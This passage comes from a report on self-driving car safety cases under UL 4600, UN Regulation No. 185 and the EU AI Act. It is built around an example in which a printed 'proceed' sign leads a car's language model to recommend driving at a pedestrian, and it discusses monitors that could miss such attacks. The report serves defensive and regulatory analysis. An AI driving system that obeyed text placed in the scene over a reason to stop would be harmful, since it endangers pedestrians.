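The third sub-claim is that an attack will work for only a limited time after somebody first uses it. It does not ensure that the car stops at the crossing. UL 4600 supports this sub-claim with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. Wagner and Carlan distinguish these indicators from evidence, which developers generally collect before an assessment to support a claim. An indicator detects situations in which the claim may be false.

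Wagner and Carlan divide the indicators into lagging ones, such as crashes and near misses, and leading ones, such as the rate of perception failures. For the command-sign example, a useful leading indicator is the number of times the language model's output is to drive on while the independent check detects a pedestrian. The car stops each time, so the developer learns of the problem before anyone gets hurt.

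The location of these conflicts is also informative. Suppose they happen by chance on one approach in 10,000, and a fleet makes 20 approaches an hour to each of 1,000 crossings. Two chance conflicts at the same crossing within an hour would happen only about once in three weeks across the whole fleet. If two conflicts within an hour set off an alarm, a sign that works on every car would trigger it with the second car. Staff could look at the camera images and switch off the language model's advice in that area the same day. A confusing advertisement might cause repeated alarms at one crossing, but the developer would want to know about that as well.

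As evidence, the developer needs the written thresholds, proof that the cars record both the image and the recommendation, and drills that measure the time from first conflict to response. Wagner and Carlan argue that a violation in operation should trigger remediation, which may mean grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause.

This sub-claim would fail if an attack hid the pedestrian from both the planner and the check, because the records would contain no conflict and the first sign of the attack could be a collision. It would also fail if the developer used monitoring as an excuse for a weak release. Wagner and Carlan warn against setting low initial goals on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs.

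### Answering a checklist with prose

A developer could answer every prompt in UL 4600 with well-written paragraphs and still build a car that obeys placards. A sentence such as "the planner gives scene text appropriate weight" addresses the topic, but no test result could contradict it. Salay and colleagues make a related criticism of Aurora's public framework. They object that even its most detailed claims, such as "The systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design", never reach the level of individual components. Aurora's private safety case may well do so, but the public claim sounds complete without giving a reader anything to measure.

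Supporters reply that UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who should catch a missing topic or a claim with no evidence. But the *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the assessor's job as mainly an audit of completeness and traceability, with experts within the development team doing the substantive technical assessment. The assessor may also be an employee of the developer, although Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A company that conforms earns no special certificate and need not announce the result, so the public may never learn whether an assessment took place.

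Independent assessment therefore answers only part of the criticism. An auditor can confirm that the sentence about appropriate weight links to a test report, but may lack the expertise to notice that the tests used only plain signs. For printed commands, the assessor should have access to a red team, or at least someone who has read the research on optimised signs.

Indicators are a stronger reply because they can prove a claim wrong whatever the quality of the prose. They also force the developer to replace terms like "appropriate weight", which have no measurable threshold, with events that can be counted, such as a car moving towards an occupied crossing after its language model recommended driving on. An assessor could reasonably reject any claim about text if the developer cannot name an observation that would disprove it.

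Field indicators stay at zero until somebody attacks, so a year without incidents may mean that the car resists printed commands or that nobody put one up. The developer can get an earlier signal by measuring, for each software release, how long a red team takes to find a sign that makes the language model recommend driving on. If that time drops from a month to a day after an update, the car has become easier to attack, even if it still stops at every crossing.

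## UN Regulation No. 185 and safety cases required by law

Writing a safety case under UL 4600 is voluntary, but UN Regulation No. 185 will make a safety case a legal condition for approving a self-driving car in many countries. The car in the command-sign example would fail the regulation's main benchmark, because a careful human driver would not follow a sign's instruction if it meant driving at a pedestrian. However, an authority might not test for this before the car goes on sale.

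### Two instruments with different legal force

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions with largely the same technical content. Both cover systems that do all the driving under stated conditions, including those that can ask a person to take over.

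UN Regulation No. 185 and its parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN Regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognize each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides whether and how to turn it into domestic law. China already has its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to July 2026. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

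According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives a longer timetable for Regulation No. 185. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of adoption, which points to the end of January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date, is not bound by it when it enters into force.

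### What the manufacturer has to produce

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely less on tests with fixed pass marks than on a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

The safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to manage safety from development until after the cars are on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft global regulation, notes that the system includes periodic independent audits, internal and external. These audits examine the organization more than the car, so for printed commands, the auditor would want to see how news of a published attack reaches the people who write the safety case.

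A company with a weak process could still pass the audit. A July 2026 proposal for the official guidance, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, replaces a sentence about ensuring "effective communication channels" with one that focuses on whether channels exist. Under that wording, a mailing list between the safety and security teams could satisfy the auditor even if nobody read it. A similar proposal replaces the expectation that companies develop staff competence with a check that they have training plans.

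The safety case must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The main difference from UL 4600 is who reviews it. According to Inside Global Tech, depending on the country, either the approval authority reviews it under Regulation No. 185 or a designated assessor does so under the global version. UL 4600 allows the assessor to be an employee of the developer.

After release, the manufacturer has to monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use the findings to update its list of hazards. Each car also carries a data recorder for automated driving, which Sidley describes as storing safety-related performance data with protection against tampering. To investigate a printed command, investigators would need those data to include the camera image and the language model's recommendation.

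### The competent and careful driver

The January 2026 draft required an automated driving system to "perform at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers have to explain how they apply this benchmark. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) mentions two approaches, one based on a reference driver and one on behaviour. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later version adds that no single approach is presumed better.

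A reference driver is a model of a person with a set reaction time, say one second. In the command-sign example, the car is 30 metres from the crossing at 36 km/h. The reference driver covers ten metres before braking and seven while braking, and stops 13 metres short of the crossing. The collision is therefore avoidable, and a car that hits the pedestrian has done worse than the benchmark. The behavioural approach gives the same answer more directly, since a careful driver gives way to somebody on the crossing regardless of any placard.

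The draft had a separate requirement, quoted by Sidley, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". A manufacturer could not meet it by showing a low average crash rate across its whole fleet. Manufacturers might prefer a fleet-wide comparison, but a car that obeys placards could still pass that test.

The manufacturer could reply that whoever put up the sign caused the collision. That person may well be to blame, but a careful human driver would have passed the same sign and stopped. The authority can therefore find that the car fell short of that standard without deciding whether the sign was an attack, a prank or a faded roadworks notice. This avoids the dispute over whether ISO 21448 or ISO/SAE 21434 covers the case.

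Applied to other attacks, the benchmark separates those that fool only machines from those that would fool people too:

| Interference | What a careful human would do | Consequence for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Printed "proceed" sign at an occupied crossing | Stop for the pedestrian | Falls short if it drives on |
| Stickers on a stop sign | Recognize the sign and stop | Falls short if it drives through |
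| Infrared laser that hides a pedestrian from the lidar | See the pedestrian as usual | Falls short if it does not brake |
| Stop sign removed from an unfamiliar junction | Possibly drive through | May meet the benchmark even if it drives through |
| Convincing counterfeit "ROAD CLOSED" sign | Turn round | Meets the benchmark if it turns round |

In the fourth row, a car with a map of stop signs could do better than a person, but the benchmark alone would not require it to. A safety team working under ISO 21448 might set aside attacks like those in the first three rows because they are deliberate, but under Regulation No. 185 that is not a valid reason to exclude them.

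Under draft guidance proposed by SAE International and summarized by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a manufacturer has to analyse the root cause of any collision during its own road tests or the authority's confirmatory tests. If the driving system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer has to show before approval that it has dealt with the factors responsible.

### Cybersecurity, signs and AI in the rules

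The published accounts of the two regulations and their guidance deal with some parts of the command-sign example and not others:

| Subject | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Required in general terms |
| Analysis of attacks | Left to UN Regulation No. 155 |
| Misuse | Covered where foreseeable, with the example of a user touching the manual controls |
| Written instructions from police and similar officials | Covered in the draft guidance |
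| Driving by a single AI model | On the list for later amendments |
| False signs, adversarial inputs, deliberate changes to the road scene | Not mentioned |

The second row relies on *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a blog post by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT that describes the new framework as consistent with Regulation No. 155. The last row is based on summaries, which can omit clauses, so a manufacturer should search the full legal text before treating the subject as unregulated.

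The guidance on officials, whom it calls "road safety agents", comes closest to the printed command. In the April version, cars need strategies to detect and respond to these agents' instructions, which may come as lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. The examples are pulling over, giving way, stopping after a collision, moving out of the way, avoiding a certain road and not overtaking. A car that ignored all text might therefore miss instructions it is supposed to follow, but the ability to read them also lets it read forged ones.

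None of the six examples requires the car to enter an occupied space, so a developer can follow the guidance and keep the rule that text never cancels a reason to stop. "Move out of the way" calls for motion, but the car can wait for a gap. A further proposal, reported by GlobalAutoRegs, would make the driving system itself always responsible for responding as well as detecting, and would delete two examples that involve remote intervention. If this proposal is adopted, a developer may find it harder to rely on remote staff to decide whether a police officer's board is genuine.

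The regulation also limits unreasonable disruption to traffic, which discourages the crudest defence of stopping for every unfamiliar sign and waiting for help.

The rules are technology-neutral on AI, as Siddartha Khastgir observes in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). They set requirements for how the car drives, whatever software drives it. In October 2026, Japan proposed a three-step review of cars that use one AI model from perception to decision. Its paper says it is difficult to see how such a model decides, to reproduce its behaviour and to find root causes after an accident. All three difficulties would hamper an investigation of a printed command. The drafting group's final amendments are due by January 2029.

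The Netherlands has instead proposed an AI management system that would cover training data, model development, testing and changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need to approve a vehicle again after each model update. According to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29's 2023 draft guidance on AI was stricter and recommended recertification for updates that significantly modify certified functions. The stricter approach looks safer for printed commands, because an update that makes a model better at reading text could also make it easier to command. However, repeated approval would be slow, and it would help only if the authority tested the model's response to signs each time.

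### Would an authority look for the sign?

Inside Global Tech expects regulators to audit the manufacturer's scenarios to check that they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. A sign with a printed command should count as one, because people put up home-made signs all the time, the research is public, and a manufacturer can cheaply test how its own car responds. A manufacturer could argue otherwise, since researchers have not shown the effect on a full-size road car.

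A thorough audit could still miss a vulnerability to text placed in the scene. A European Commission proposal for the guidance measures coverage by four items: the operating environment, the driving skills required, the type of scenario and the rules of the road. A test in which a pedestrian crosses in daylight would count under all four. A manufacturer could therefore achieve full coverage of pedestrian crossings on these items without ever testing with such text.

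The authority can also run confirmatory tests, on a track or in simulation. Under the draft guidance, the assessor chooses scenarios based on the driving system, its operating conditions and the scenarios in the safety case, and may consider the manufacturer's safety claims. A manufacturer that claims text cannot authorize motion therefore gives the assessor a reason to test with a printed sign, which the assessor would not have if the safety case never mentioned text. As a result, a more careful manufacturer could face a harder test. However, the assessor may test outside the declared operating conditions, so a manufacturer cannot prevent the test by excluding unofficial signs from those conditions.

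A British paper from September 2026 finds that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provision, so they may not be tested, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The guidance adds no obligations, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption. The regulation could be in force for over a month before the guidance is final.

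The threat analysis under Regulation No. 155 could also address the sign, but a different authority may have reviewed that analysis. One proposal would have a single authority issue both the management-system certificates and the vehicle's approval. That authority could more easily notice a hazard that neither the safety case nor the security file covers. Industry groups object that manufacturers would need two or three approvals of the same management system.

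The British government and its approval agency have considered letting a supplier obtain separate approval for a driving system that a carmaker would then install. Their paper warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear. If the supplier assumed that the carmaker's collision check would override bad advice, and the carmaker assumed that the supplier's model ignored placards, neither company would have dealt with the sign.

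### Would the event be reportable?

A collision would be reportable as a "critical occurrence". According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal for the guidance removes collisions from the list of failures to meet driving requirements, but only because they are already reportable in that category. Whether events without a collision are reportable depends on wording that was still under discussion in mid-2026. Another proposal, also summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, counts systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements as reportable failures. SAE International proposed that a performance problem count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion.

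| Event at the crossing | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| The car hits the pedestrian | Yes |
| Several cars obey the sign but brake at the last moment | Probably, as a repeated failure |
| One car does so once | Uncertain: severe, but apparently rare |
| The language model recommends driving on, and the planner overrules it | Probably not, because the car drove correctly |

The third row is the most worrying because judging by frequency makes sense for a fault that appears at a steady rate, but not for a sign that anyone can copy. The manufacturer should treat the first case as evidence of an unreasonable risk.

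The event in the last row would serve as a leading indicator in a UL 4600 safety case, but the indicators regulators are studying would not detect it. The European Commission tested two on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both measure how close a car comes to hitting something, so a car that stops properly despite its language model's recommendation to proceed would look normal.

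### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their output, and lists adversarial examples among the possible attacks. A printed command fits that description well. But Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by the EU's vehicle type-approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 15. It instead requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing new rules for AI safety components under those laws. Article 15 can therefore affect a type-approved car only through a vehicle rule that adopts its content. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a manufacturer should confirm that this division still holds before relying on it.

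The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already require manufacturers to provide documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks and to have a safety management system. Manufacturers in Europe therefore have similar duties even before Regulation No. 185 applies.

### The United States

No federal rule in the United States requires a safety case for a self-driving car. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that there was no federal safety rule for automated driving systems. American support for the global regulation does not change domestic law, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the text into its own regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A requirement to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable would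 be hard to write as a standard of that kind.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. It opened a request for comments on 31 July 2026 that is due to run for a year. In Congress, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Until such a law passes, whether a developer must produce a safety case depends on the state where it operates. A company that also wants to sell its cars in Europe or Japan will need a safety case for approval there, and could use the same document in the United States.
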